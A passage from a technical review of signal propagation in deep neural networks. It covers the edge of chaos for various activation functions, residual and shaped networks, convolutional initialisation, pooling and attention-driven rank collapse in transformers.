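In a tanh network, the stretch factor also depends on q*, so larger weights can compensate for larger biases and the edge is a curve. Hayou and colleagues prove that the edge is also a curve for ELU, which equals eˣ − 1 for negative x and x for positive x. The same is true of Swish, also called SiLU, which multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

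ReLU is also unusual away from its critical point, because without biases its correlation map is the same at every σ_w². Changing the weight variance multiplies both inputs' signals by the same factor, which cancels from the correlation. In a bias-free ReLU network, "chaotic" therefore refers only to exploding signals and gradients. At σ_w² = 4, for example, squared signals and squared gradients double in every layer, yet two similar inputs still become more alike.

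### How the kink speeds up the loss of similarity

The ReLU map without biases has a closed form, which Hayou and colleagues derive:

f(c) = c + (√(1 − c²) − c arccos c)/π

Its slope is 1 at c = 1, as on any edge, but its second derivative, 1/(π√(1 − c²)), is infinite there. The usual expansion in whole powers of ε = 1 − c fails, and one layer gives

ε_next ≈ ε − 0.30 ε^(3/2)

The power 3/2 comes from the neurons where two similar signals fall on opposite sides of zero, the same neurons that made ReLU more sensitive to weak dropout. At ε = 0.01, a ReLU layer removes 3% of the remaining difference between two inputs, while a layer of the erf network on the edge removes 0.4%. The ratio between these fractions grows as ε shrinks, because the ReLU fraction is proportional to √ε and the erf fraction is proportional to ε.

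To solve the recursion, follow 1/√ε, which grows by about 0.15 per layer. At large depth this gives

1 − c ≈ 9π²/(2l²) ≈ 44/l²

Two inputs that start at c = 0.6 have these correlations in the two networks:

| Layers passed | erf, on the edge | ReLU, He initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.757 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.829 | 0.907 |
| 20 | 0.895 | 0.958 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.997 |

Only a jump in the activation function's slope matters here. Hayou and colleagues prove the slower 1/l law for functions whose second derivative is smooth except at a few points. This class includes tanh, Swish and ELU, even though ELU's second derivative jumps at zero.

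The kink also changes the neural tangent kernel. At each layer, the recursion multiplies the entry for two different inputs by f′(c) and adds about q*. On the edge, f′(c) at depth l is about 1 − 2/l for a smooth function and 1 − 3/l for ReLU. If the entry grows as A l q*, each layer must raise it by A q*, so A = 1 − 2A for a smooth function and A = 1 − 3A for ReLU. The entry therefore grows as lq*/3 for a smooth function and lq*/4 for ReLU, while the diagonal entries grow as lq* in both cases.

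For m training images, the condition number of the ReLU kernel therefore tends to (m + 3)/3, as Xiao and colleagues found, compared with (m + 2)/2 for smooth functions. However, ReLU's predictions fade sooner. In the ten-image example at ten layers, the average prediction is 0.46 for ReLU and 0.62 for erf on the edge. Better conditioning can therefore come with weaker predictions even among networks on the edge.

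### Do smooth functions train better?

Hayou and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions for deep networks because they preserve information about how similar two inputs are through more layers. They tested this on fully connected networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons, trained with SGD for 100 epochs. The table gives test accuracy for networks initialised on the edge of chaos, the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases.

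| | MNIST, 10 epochs | MNIST, 100 epochs | CIFAR-10, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 66.8% | 93.6% | 36.6% |
| Tanh | 89.8% | 97.2% | 44.1% |
| ELU | 96.1% | 97.6% | 46–48% |

The ELU result for CIFAR-10 is 45.8% in one table and 47.8% in another. When the same networks were initialised in the ordered phase, at σ_w = σ_b = 1, accuracy stayed at about 10% for all three functions.

The ranking fits the theory, and the gap on MNIST is largest early in training, when an easier start should help most. But the decay law cannot explain why ELU learned faster than tanh, since both follow 1/l. The three functions also differ in their average output, which affects the kernel, and in how easily they saturate. The experiment is stronger evidence for choosing ELU or tanh over ReLU in very deep plain networks than for smoothness as the reason.

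Adding batch normalisation to the networks on the edge of chaos did not help in any of these cases. The tanh network's accuracy fell to about 10% on both datasets. The ReLU network still reached 93.1% on MNIST, which is surprising at 200 layers because ReLU networks with batch normalisation had a limit of about 50 layers in other experiments.

### Mixing two activation functions

ReLU preserves the size of a signal exactly, which no smooth nonlinear function does by itself. In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) obtained the same effect by combining two smooth functions. Before training, they randomly assign each neuron either tanh or Swish, and this assignment stays fixed. They use no biases and set the weight variance so that very small signals neither grow nor shrink.

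Under these conditions a tanh network loses signal size as 1/l, while Swish makes small signals grow. In a wide layer, the average of φ² over the neurons is the weighted average of the values for the two functions, so the fraction p of Swish neurons controls the balance directly. For small signals, tanh contributes q − 2q² to this average and Swish contributes q/4 + 3q²/16. The q² terms cancel when

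(3/16)p = 2(1 − p)

which gives p = 32/35, or about 0.91.

In simulations with 20 layers of 500 neurons, the balance was at p ≈ 0.83 for inputs of variance 1 and at about 0.89 for inputs of variance 0.05. Networks with more Swish amplified small differences between inputs, and networks with more tanh shrank them. Mixing ReLU with tanh produced no such transition, because ReLU has no q² term to cancel the one from tanh.

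At the balance point, χ₁ is 1 and the signal keeps its size, so inputs slowly become alike, as they do elsewhere on the edge. The mixture therefore prevents the signal fading that occurs with tanh at zero bias, but it doesn't preserve correlations as that exceptional case does.

Lesser and Chowdhury then trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate p, and the peak was closer to 0.83 on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST. They treat this as evidence that the transition matters for learning. But, as they acknowledge, a signal can't grow or fade much in two layers, so having two kinds of neuron may help for some other reason.

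They also trained networks with four hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, with half of the training labels randomly reassigned. Networks with mostly tanh neurons, which were on the ordered side, memorised the wrong labels fastest and lost the most test accuracy. The fixed-kernel theory instead predicts that chaotic networks memorise fastest. The experiment is a poor test of that prediction, which concerns very deep networks, because it used only four hidden layers and one learning rate. Still, the result suggests that knowing a shallow network's phase is little help in predicting what it will memorise.

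### What a skip connection does to the correlation

A residual layer adds its output to the signal it received:

zᵢˡ = zᵢˡ⁻¹ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼˡ φ(zⱼˡ⁻¹) + bᵢˡ

The first term is the skip connection. To follow two inputs through this layer, multiply their pre-activations and average over the new weights and biases. The products of the old signal with the new part average to zero, because the new weights and biases have mean zero. That leaves

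q_abˡ = q_abˡ⁻¹ + σ_w² E[φ(u₁) φ(u₂)] + σ_b²

Let r be the share of the total signal size that comes from the new part, and let f be the correlation map of the same layer without its skip connection. Dividing by the signal size gives

c_next = (1 − r)c + r f(c)

A residual layer changes the correlation by only a fraction r of the amount that a plain layer would. During backpropagation, the squared gradient grows by a factor of 1 + σ_w² E[φ′(z)²] per layer. This factor is never below 1, so gradients cannot vanish.

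In a ReLU network without biases, r is the same in every layer. At σ_w² = 2 the new part is as large as the old signal, so r is 1/2 and the squared signal doubles in each layer. The correlation c still approaches 1, with 1 − c shrinking as 1/l², but 1 − c is four times as large as in the plain network. Hayou and colleagues prove that the power of l is the same with and without skip connections.

The recursion also explains why κ still tends to (m + 3)/3 in a ReLU network with skip connections, as Xiao and colleagues found, even though the kernel's entries grow exponentially. A smaller r brings the layer's slope at a given correlation closer to 1, but it also leaves the correlation further from 1 at a given depth. These two effects cancel, so the slope is again about 1 − 3/l and the off-diagonal entries still approach a quarter of the diagonal ones.

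### From exponential to polynomial decay

Skip connections affect a tanh network much more. Tanh outputs never exceed 1 in magnitude, so each layer adds at most σ_w² + σ_b² to the signal size. The signal size grows in proportion to depth, and r falls roughly as 1/l, so later layers change the correlation less and less.

Once the signal is large, tanh returns nearly +1 or −1, and without biases the correlation between two such outputs is (2/π) arcsin c. Near c = 0, this is about 0.64c. A layer that moves the correlation a fraction 1/l of the way to this value removes a fraction 0.36/l of it, so the correlation decays as l^(−0.36). Going ten times deeper lowers it by a factor of about 2.3. In the plain chaotic erf network, the distance to c* falls by the same factor every eight layers.

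Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, proved this law. With biases, the correlation settles above 0 and the exponent lies between 0.36 and 0.5. They also studied a fuller layer, with one set of weights before the activation function and another after it, and powers of ReLU, which return x^a for positive x. The growth rates for the fuller layer are:

| Activation function | Signal size | Approach of the correlation to its limit | Squared gradient, going back |
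|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | proportional to l | power of l | exponential in √l |
| ReLU | exponential in l | 1/l² | exponential in l |
| Power of ReLU, a between 3/4 and 1 | power of l | power of l | power of l |

Gradients in the tanh network grow more slowly than exponentially because only neurons near the centre of the tanh curve pass them on, and when signals grow, the share of these neurons falls with depth l as 1/√l. Doubling the depth multiplies the logarithm of the gradient's growth by about 1.4, compared with 2 in a plain chaotic network.

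The exponential growth in the ReLU network applies to δ, the loss's sensitivity to a neuron's value. From the last layer back to the first, δ grows at the same rate as the signal shrinks, so the weight gradients, which are products of the two, have about the same size in every layer. The growth can still cause numerical overflow, which happened after about 100 layers in one set of simulations.

### Which quantity predicts accuracy?

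Yang and Schoenholz trained grids of residual networks on MNIST and found that which of these quantities predicted test accuracy depended on the activation function.

For tanh, gradient growth set the limit. In theory, the logarithm of this growth is proportional to σ_w√L, where σ_w² is the variance of the weights before the activation function. At each depth, the largest weight variance that still gave the best accuracy followed σ_w²L = 145 for the fuller layers. By this rule, a 100-layer network can have a weight variance of up to 1.45, and a 200-layer network half that. Changing the balance between weights and biases while holding gradient growth fixed hardly changed the best depth.

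ReLU networks were most accurate at the greatest depths that did not cause numerical overflow, where gradients had grown the most. Signal size, gradient and the squared distance between two inputs all grow at the same rate in these networks, so the ReLU runs cannot show which of them predicts accuracy. In runs with powers of ReLU, where the three can be told apart, the distance between inputs predicted accuracy well but the gradient did not.

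The correlation did not predict accuracy in any of their experiments. In plain networks, by contrast, its depth scale marks how deep a network can be and still train. The difference may arise because correlations in residual networks change too slowly to limit training at these depths. The success of the distance measure is harder to interpret. A network with larger signals has a larger kernel, so it learns faster at a given learning rate, and the distance may partly reflect this speed.

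The experiments show that the best initial variance for a residual network depends on its depth. He initialisation, which ignores depth, is therefore not generally the best choice for such networks. The networks tested had neither convolutions nor batch normalisation, so the numbers do not carry over directly to a standard ResNet.

Skip connections give a network with L residual layers 2ᴸ paths of varying lengths, because at every layer the gradient can go through the weights or around them. If the weights contribute a share r of the squared gradient at each layer, a typical path passes through the weights of only about rL layers, or 5 out of 100 when r is 0.05. *Transforming Rank* (2026) reports that such short paths dominate the gradient between input and output. It argues that skip connections help mainly by preserving the gradient's rank, the number of independent directions it can take,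 and not just its size. The dominance of short paths raises the question of whether anyone has made truly deep networks trainable, or only networks that behave like shallower ones.

### Shaping the correlation map

If skip connections work by making each layer change the correlation only a little, a modified activation function should be able to do the same. Leaky ReLU provides an exact example. According to *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, its correlation map at the critical point is

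f(c) = c + r (√(1 − c²) − c arccos c)/π, where r = (1 − α)²/(1 + α²)

This is the map of a ReLU residual layer whose residual branch contributes a fraction r of the signal. At α = 0 the layer is a plain ReLU layer, and at α = 1 it is linear and leaves every correlation unchanged.

*Deep Learning without Shortcuts* chooses α so that F(0) is 0.9 or 0.95, where F is the map of the whole network, f applied once for each layer. The outputs for two uncorrelated inputs then have that correlation, however many layers the network has. The result is a tailored rectifier, a leaky ReLU whose slope depends on the depth.

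For a chain of 50 layers and F(0) = 0.9, the slope is α ≈ 0.43. An ordinary ReLU network reaches a correlation of 0.9 after about 12 layers and 0.99 after 50. The tailored 50-layer network therefore has roughly the same correlation map as a 12-layer ReLU network. Its condition number and predictions in the fixed-kernel theory should also be close to those of the shallower network.

Deep Kernel Shaping, the earlier method from *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, works with smooth functions. It scales and shifts the input and output of φ using four constants that stay fixed during training. The constants keep the signal size at 1 and keep small errors in size from growing or shrinking on average. They also set F(0) to 0 and F′(1) to a modest value such as 1.5.

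These last two conditions keep F close to a straight line. As for a single layer, the slope at c = 1 is the average power of c in the power series, weighted by the coefficients. Since F(0) = 0, there is no constant term, so an average of 1.5 requires the coefficient of c to be at least 0.5. An average of exactly 1 would make the network linear, and its weights would have to change a lot before it could compute anything nonlinear.

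Deep Kernel Shaping puts a network slightly on the chaotic side. In a chain of 50 layers, F′(1) = 1.5 means a stretch factor of 1.008 per layer, so squared distances between similar inputs grow by only 50% over all 50 layers. Tailored rectifiers keep the network exactly on the edge of chaos. *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* also describes a version for smooth activation functions that keeps χ₁ = 1 and makes the second derivative of f at c = 1 inversely proportional to the depth. All of these methods make each layer closer to linear as the network gets deeper.

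### Results on ImageNet

*Deep Learning without Shortcuts* compares the methods on ImageNet, using convolutional networks based on ResNets but without skip connections or normalisation. The networks are trained with SGD or K-FAC, which estimates the curvature of the loss and uses it to adjust each step. The table gives validation accuracy after 90 epochs.

| | 50 layers, K-FAC | 50 layers, SGD | 101 layers, K-FAC | 101 layers, SGD |
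|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | 76.4% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| ReLU on the edge | 72.6% | 63.7% | 71.8% | 41.6% |
| Deep Kernel Shaping, softplus | 74.3% | 71.8% | 73.9% | 68.3% |
| Tailored rectifier | 74.6% | 71.0% | 74.2% | 70.0% |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. Initialising at the edge of chaos is not enough to make a deep plain network competitive, and with SGD such a network performs much worse at 101 layers than at 50. Tailored rectifiers remove most of that loss. Plain networks that use them, trained for 180 epochs with K-FAC, come within 0.6 points of the ResNet at 50 layers and 1.7 points at 101 layers.

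Normalisation gave lower accuracy than fixing the negative slope in advance to suit the depth. With SGD, batch normalisation raised the accuracy of the 50-layer ReLU network without skip connections to 72.6%, but the 101-layer network reached only 43.4%. Layer normalisation lowered the accuracy of both. Learning the slope during training, starting from ReLU or from a slope of 0.25, also gave lower accuracy than fixing it in advance.

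The optimiser matters almost as much as the activation function. With 50-layer tailored networks, SGD's accuracy began to drop at batch sizes above 512, so the batch size of 1,024 explains part of its deficit in the table. But K-FAC was still 1.8 points ahead at a batch size of 128, and even at 512 SGD needed just over twice as many epochs to match it. *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* suggests that networks without skip connections have a less favourable loss curvature, which hurts SGD more. The correlation map is a property of the untrained network and does not describe the loss surface during training.

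Restoring weak skip connections, which carried 64% of the signal size, let tailored networks match the standard ResNets exactly at both depths with K-FAC, still without normalisation. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* had similarly found that networks using Deep Kernel Shaping trained at ResNet speed with SGD if they had skip connections, but needed K-FAC or a comparable optimiser to do so without them.

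The Deep Kernel Shaping networks in the original experiments trained as fast as ResNets but generalised slightly worse, as one would expect of networks on the chaotic side. However, when *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* used the same activation function and K-FAC for both methods, networks on the edge did only 0.1 to 0.7 points better than slightly chaotic ones. At a total stretch of this size, it hardly matters whether a network is on the edge or slightly chaotic.

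Theorists have since studied shaped networks in their own right. *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026) cites both methods and develops a theory of deep fully connected networks with shaped activation functions.

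## What do convolution, pooling and attention change?

The boundary between order and chaos is the same in convolutional networks as in fully connected ones, but very deep convolutional networks lose information about where things are in an image. One choice of starting weights prevents this and has been used to train networks with 10,000 layers. In theory, average pooling before the output slows training but improves the predictions of a fully trained network. Attention, a central operation in language models, makes the representations of different parts of an input more alike, and skip connections and feedforward layers are needed to counteract this.

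### One boundary, many depth scales

A convolutional network has a separate group of neurons for each position in an image. The neurons at one position are its channels, and the number of channels takes the place of the width. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, developed the mean-field theory for networks with many channels. They follow the average product of the pre-activations at two positions, α and α′, which may lie in one image or in two. For a one-dimensional image and a filter that covers three neighbouring positions, this product in the next layer is

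(1/3) Σ_β (σ_w² E[φ(u(α+β)) φ(u(α′+β))] + σ_b²), with β = −1, 0, 1

where u(α) is the pre-activation at position α in the layer below. The expression in the outer brackets is the fully connected recursion. A convolutional layer therefore does to every pair of positions what a fully connected layer does to a pair of inputs, and then averages over neighbouring pairs.

If every pair of positions has already settled at correlation c*, the averaging in a convolution changes nothing, so the fixed points and the boundary χ₁ = 1 are the same as in fully connected networks. In the ordered phase, all positions in an image approach the same value, and in the chaotic phase they become dissimilar. Gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase, as they do in fully connected networks.

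To test the theory, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues trained tanh networks with 10 to 600 layers on MNIST for up to 100,000 steps, with a bias variance of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The region of high training accuracy followed the curve 6ξ_c, the same multiple Schoenholz and colleagues found for fully connected networks.

The averaging does matter before the correlations settle. Two images may resemble each other closely in one corner and hardly at all in another, and each layer blurs this profile of similarity a little. Any such profile is a sum of waves, and close to the fixed point each wave evolves on its own. If the n positions form a ring, a layer multiplies a wave that repeats k times around it by f′(c*) and also by

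λ = (1 + 2 cos(2πk/n)) / 3

A constant profile has k = 0 and λ = 1, so its depth scale is the usual ξ_c. All other waves have shorter depth scales, even on the edge of chaos. There, the slowest-decaying of these waves shrinks by a factor of e every 4.6 layers with 8 positions, and every 78 layers with 32 positions. A very deep network on the edge therefore retains some information about how similar two images are on average, but almost none about where they are similar.

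### Dynamical isometry

On the edge, the squared length of a small change stays the same on average from layer to layer, but some directions can be stretched far more than others. For example, 100 wide layers of Gaussian weights with no activation function, at σ_w² = 1, multiply squared lengths by 1 on average over all directions. The largest factor is about 270, so most of the others must be far below 1. Gradient descent then learns quickly along a few directions and very slowly along the rest.

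A network has dynamical isometry if the singular values of its input-output Jacobian, the factors by which it stretches small changes in different directions, are all close to 1. This requires orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve every length, unlike Gaussian matrices. The activation function must also be almost linear over the range of the signal, as tanh is when q* is small, near the zero-bias end of the edge.

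Xiao, Bahri and colleagues found a construction in the wavelet literature that generates random orthogonal convolutional filters, which preserve the length of every image. They then trained two 4,000-layer networks with the same weight variance on MNIST. The one with Gaussian weights was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000 steps. The one with orthogonal weights passed 60% within one epoch and reached 95% after 10,000 steps.

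Orthogonal weights made deep networks easy to train, but they did not make them generalise well. On CIFAR-10, networks with 32 to 8,192 layers all reached 100% training accuracy, except the deepest, whose training was stopped early. Test accuracy fell with depth, to about 70% at 2,048 layers, and the deepest network did only slightly better than a fully connected one. All of these networks started on the edge of chaos, so starting there does not prevent a network from memorising its training images and doing worse on new ones.

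### Training 10,000 layers

If the blurring causes this loss, stopping the filters from averaging should prevent it. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues let the weight variance differ across the filter. When all the variance is at the centre, λ is 1 for every wave, so no wave has a finite depth scale on the edge of chaos. Delta-orthogonal initialisation puts all the variance at the centre and also uses orthogonal weights. The centre of each filter starts as a random orthogonal matrix over the channels, and every other weight starts at zero. Each such layer therefore processes every position separately at first, and can pass information between positions only after training has moved the other weights away from zero.

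An experiment with Gaussian weights supports the explanation. It compared five ways of spreading the variance across the filter, from all at the centre to perfectly even. Test accuracy fell faster with depth when the spread was more even, and with a perfectly even spread it was already below 70% at 259 layers.

With the delta-orthogonal initialisation, tanh networks with 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers all trained in a number of epochs that did not depend on depth. The networks had no skip connections, normalisation or learning-rate decay. The 10,000-layer network reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. It had 128 channels, as did the others, so its depth was about 80 times its width, far outside the regime in which mean-field theory is exact.

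Extra depth did not improve accuracy, though, and 82% was the best result at any depth for this design, which shrinks the image to 8 by 8 positions in its first layers to save computation. A 50-layer network that kept the full image size reached 89.9%, about as good as the best earlier result that Xiao, Bahri and colleagues could find for a tanh network. They conclude that test accuracy stops improving after tens or hundreds of layers in plain convolutional networks. If so, skip connections and normalisation probably give a network better functions to choose from, as well as making it easier to train.

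### Flattening or pooling

The readout of a convolutional network turns its final grid of positions into a single prediction. A flattened readout gives each position its own weights. With global average pooling, the network averages each channel over all d positions, then applies one set of weights to the averages.

Xiao and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on trainability and generalisation, worked out what each choice does to the neural tangent kernel. With flattening, the entry for two images is the average over matching positions, which means position 1 with position 1, and so on. In a deep network only the constant wave is left, which is why this readout gives almost the same kernel as a fully connected network. With pooling, the entry is the average over all d² pairs of positions. For an image paired with itself, only d of these pairs match a position with itself and have the large diagonal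 value p. The other pairs have roughly the off-diagonal value s. The diagonal entry therefore becomes

s + (p − s)/d

while the off-diagonal entries stay the same. Pooling divides the excess of the diagonal by the number of positions.

This excess determines both the condition number and the prediction. The table applies the formula to the ten training images and the 20-layer erf networks, with 64 positions. The calculation assumes that any two positions in one image are as similar as two images of the same class, and that two images are equally similar at every pair of positions.

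| | κ, flattened | κ, pooled | Prediction, flattened | Prediction, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 4,500 | 290,000 | 0.77 | 0.995 |
| Edge | 9.3 | 530 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Chaotic | 1.3 | about 20 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The predictions are too optimistic for real photographs, where a patch of sky in one image carries little information about a patch of grass in another, but the direction of the change holds generally. In the ordered phase and on the edge, pooling makes κ about d times larger. On the edge, its limit rises from (m + 2)/2 to (md + 2)/2 for m images. Xiao and colleagues confirmed this with exact kernels for 12 and 20 images of 36 positions. In the chaotic phase, κ still tends to 1, and pooling makes the mean predictor d times larger, though it still shrinks with depth.

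Because the quantities change exponentially with depth, a factor of d is equivalent to only a fixed number of layers. For 64 positions, pooling lets the chaotic erf network generalise about 15 layers deeper, but it makes the ordered network as slow to train as a flattened one about 11 layers deeper.

To see both effects, Xiao and colleagues computed the test accuracy of infinitely wide networks, again with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a grid of depths and weight variances. The limits for both readouts fell at the same depth scales as in their training runs. But along a strip in the ordered phase, the flattened network did much better than the pooled one, which is surprising because pooling usually helps in practice.

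Xiao and colleagues attribute the strip to the factor d in their formula for the mean predictor. That formula contains no d in the ordered phase, so the larger κ, which they discuss in an appendix, is a better explanation. With unlimited training and exact arithmetic, κ would not matter, and pooling should do at least as well as flattening. The strip is therefore probably a region where the pooled network has not finished learning, or where rounding errors outweigh the small differences between images.

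They also use the flattened kernel to explain why accuracy fell towards that of a fully connected network in the 2018 experiments. The match is imperfect because those networks ended in an average pooling layer. But with pooling too, once only the constant wave survives, the convolutional layers carry no information about where in the image a feature lies.

### Checkerboards in image generators

A deconvolutional network enlarges a small grid of numbers layer by layer into an image, multiplying the resolution in each layer by a factor called the stride. The images often contain a regular checkerboard pattern, which Jacot and colleagues trace to the ordered phase.

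Two output pixels share weights in the last layer only if the distance between them is a multiple of the stride. To share weights one layer earlier, their distance must be a multiple of the stride squared, and so on. Suppose that the stride divides the distance between two pixels v times. In the ordered phase, with a smooth activation function, the normalised kernel entry for the two pixels is at most

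(1 − χ₁^(v+1)) / (1 − χ₁^L)

and approaches this limit as v grows. The entry measures how far a correction to one pixel also changes the other. With χ₁ = 0.7, five layers and a stride of 2, the limit is 0.36 for direct neighbours, 0.61 for pixels two apart, 0.79 for four apart and 0.91 for eight apart. Corrections therefore spread more strongly to pixels at regular distances than to the pixel next door, which produces a checkerboard.

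The bound is the same for any two generated images, so a correction to one changes the others in the same way. This favours collapse to a single image. In the chaotic phase, the entries for different positions shrink exponentially with depth, unless one position's input patch is a shifted copy of the other's, and the pattern loses its advantage.

Checkerboards dominated the leading eigenvectors of a three-layer generator's kernel, computed for four inputs. These eigenvectors are the patterns the network learns fastest. In experiments with faces, the plain ReLU generator collapsed to such a checkerboard, and moving it towards chaos by subtracting ReLU's mean prevented this.

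The theory also explains why Jacot and colleagues changed the learning rates and the scaling of the weights. The later layers share weights between many more pairs of pixels, so they dominate learning and favour the finest checkerboards. Giving them smaller learning rates balances the layers. Generators also produce artefacts along the borders of an image, where each neuron receives fewer inputs and its signal is weaker. Dividing by the actual number of inputs removes these artefacts in both phases. The theorem covers smooth activation functions and very deep networks, whereas the generators were shallow and used ReLU, so it is a better guide to the checkerboard pattern than to its strength.

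### How attention makes tokens alike

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each one by a vector of N numbers. In a self-attention layer, each token takes a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors and multiplies it by a random matrix V. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to

exp((Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √N)

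where Q and K are two more random matrices, called the query and key matrices, and the weights for each i add up to 1. After this step a feedforward network, the same for every token, processes each vector separately. Both steps have skip connections.

Attention averages the tokens' vectors, which makes them more alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas showed in 2021 that in a network made only of attention layers, the vectors converge doubly exponentially with depth to rank collapse, a state in which they all point along one line. Rank collapse is the counterpart of the ordered phase, except that the tokens of one input become alike, not necessarily different inputs. Two images could each collapse to a single vector, and those two vectors could still differ.

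Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) found in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that rank collapse is bad for training. If all tokens are identical, every weighted average of them is the same, so changing the attention weights has no effect on the output and the gradients of the query and key matrices are zero.

A simplified calculation shows how skip connections and feedforward layers can slow the loss of differences between tokens. Suppose the correlation c between two tokens is already close to 1. Attention then gives all tokens nearly the same average, and only the skip connection preserves their differences. If the attention output makes up a share r of the new vector's squared length, the layer multiplies 1 − c by 1 − r. Without feedforward layers, 16 attention layers shrink 1 − c by a factor of about 65,000 when r = 0.5, and by a factor of about 5 when r = 0.1.

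So skip connections slow the collapse without stopping it. A feedforward layer can reverse it if it is in the chaotic phase. Suppose that the feedforward layer would multiply 1 − c by χ on its own, and that it too contributes a share r. With its skip connection it multiplies 1 − c by 1 − r + rχ. One attention layer and one feedforward layer together preserve the differences when

(1 − r)(1 − r + rχ) = 1

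which means χ = 1 + 1/(1 − r). For small r this is just above 2, and for r = 0.5 it is 3. In an ordinary network the edge is at 1. The feedforward layers of a transformer have to be well inside the chaotic phase merely to undo the averaging.

### Two boundaries in a transformer

*Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) gives the full version, which also tracks the lengths of the vectors. It treats the tokens as particles that move from layer to layer, all starting at equal distances from each other. In the ordered phase the particles attract each other and collapse to a line. In the chaotic phase they repel each other and settle at equal distances again, so the network loses information about which tokens were more similar.

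In a fully connected network, χ₁ alone determines both whether similar signals merge and whether gradients vanish. In a transformer, these two behaviours have separate boundaries. Cowsik and colleagues define an angle exponent, the logarithm of the factor by which one block (attention plus feedforward) multiplies 1 − c near c = 1, and a gradient exponent, the rate at which gradients grow or shrink. Each exponent can be positive or negative, which gives four phases.

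The simplified calculation suggests why the boundaries differ. Attention averages away the differences between tokens but passes on any change that all tokens share. A block that preserves the differences must therefore amplify the squared length of shared changes by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Over 16 blocks, this compounds to a factor of about 65,000 at r = 0.5 and about 5 at r = 0.1. This agrees with what Cowsik and colleagues found, that gradients stay stable only at a smaller weight variance than the one that keeps tokens apart. The two boundaries come together when the skip connections dominate and the attention and feedforward layers contribute little, so these layers need to contribute less in deeper transformers.

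Language models use causal attention, in which a token can attend only to earlier ones. This breaks the symmetry between tokens that the theory assumes, so Cowsik and colleagues measured the exponents numerically. Both exponents were higher throughout, which moves the boundaries towards smaller weights and weaker layers, but the overall pattern was the same.

They then trained 16-layer transformers with tanh feedforward layers for 15 epochs on Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of food. They varied the weight variance and the strength of the layers relative to the skip connections. Low test loss required both exponents to be near zero. A formula based on the larger of the two weighted exponents closely matched the final test loss. They fitted the formula's weights to the same runs, so the match shows that two numbers can summarise these results, but not that the formula would predict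 the loss of a different model. All runs used the same learning rate, so the rate could have caused poor results on the exploding side, as it could have in the early experiments on fully connected networks.

### Does the trade-off appear in transformers?

The Food-101 experiment reports only the final test loss, so it cannot show whether a transformer with a high loss failed to fit its training images or memorised them without generalising. Xiao and colleagues' maps for convolutional networks distinguish these cases because they show training and test accuracy side by side.

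Later work on transformers has concentrated on trainability. *Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) derives formulas for the size of signals and gradients throughout a transformer. With its proposed initialisation and scaling, models with 1,000 layers trained, and deep models outperformed shallower ones with more parameters. This is evidence that great depth can be useful in a transformer. The experiments with 10,000-layer convolutional networks did not show such a benefit. However, the paper compares depths at a stable setting, not the two sides of a boundary.

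*Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (2026) describes a second way for attention to fail. When the query and key weights are small, attention is close to a plain average and the tokens collapse. When they are large, each token puts nearly all its attention on a few others. The signal survives, but training becomes unstable, which the paper calls entropy collapse. The theory covers attention, normalisation, skip connections and feedforward layers together, and produces diagrams showing which starting variances allow training.

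There is some reason to expect a trade-off between trainability and generalisation in deep transformers. Two nearly identical inputs can differ by a change that all their tokens share, and in the simplified calculation a block that keeps the tokens of one input distinct amplifies such changes. A deep transformer that avoids rank collapse could therefore be chaotic with respect to whole inputs, and memorise without generalising if its layers are strong. Testing this would require measuring training and test accuracy at a learning rate suited to each setting. For language models, the first step would be to measure how fast small differences grow or shrink from layer to layer, which nobody has yet done according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026).

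## Where is the edge of chaos in a network of finite width, and where on it should training start?

The condition χ₁ = 1 locates the edge of chaos exactly only when layers are infinitely wide. In networks of finite width N, random fluctuations move the edge towards larger weights, usually by an amount proportional to 1/N. At a width of 64, this shift visibly changes how signals travel through a deep network but hardly changes how well the network trains. Where on the edge training starts matters much more, and the best starting point depends on the network's depth.

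### Why distances shrink in most networks but not on average

A layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs by σ_w² times an average over its N neurons. Each neuron contributes φ′(z)²η² to this average, where η is the difference between the neuron's pre-activations for the two inputs, scaled to have variance 1. At infinite width the average equals its expected value, and the layer's factor is exactly χ₁. At finite width the factor is slightly above χ₁ in some layers and slightly below it in others.

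These errors do not cancel over many layers, because the factors multiply. Suppose each layer multiplies the distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the average distance over many networks stays the same. But a typical network gets about as many factors of 0.9 as of 1.1, and 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so its distance falls by about 1% every two layers. After 1,000 layers, the typical distance is 0.7% of its initial value. The distance ends up larger than it started in about one network in twenty, and in a few of these it grows enough to keep the average unchanged.

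Logarithms turn the products into sums, so the logarithm of the squared distance performs a random walk with one step per layer. Caesar calculated its drift, which is the average step:

drift = ln χ₁ + a₁/N

The number a₁ is negative because the logarithm of a fluctuating quantity is, on average, lower than the logarithm of its mean. If the average over neurons has a relative variance of v/N, the loss is v/(2N) per layer. For Gaussian weights,

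v = 3E[φ′(z)⁴] / E[φ′(z)²]² − 1

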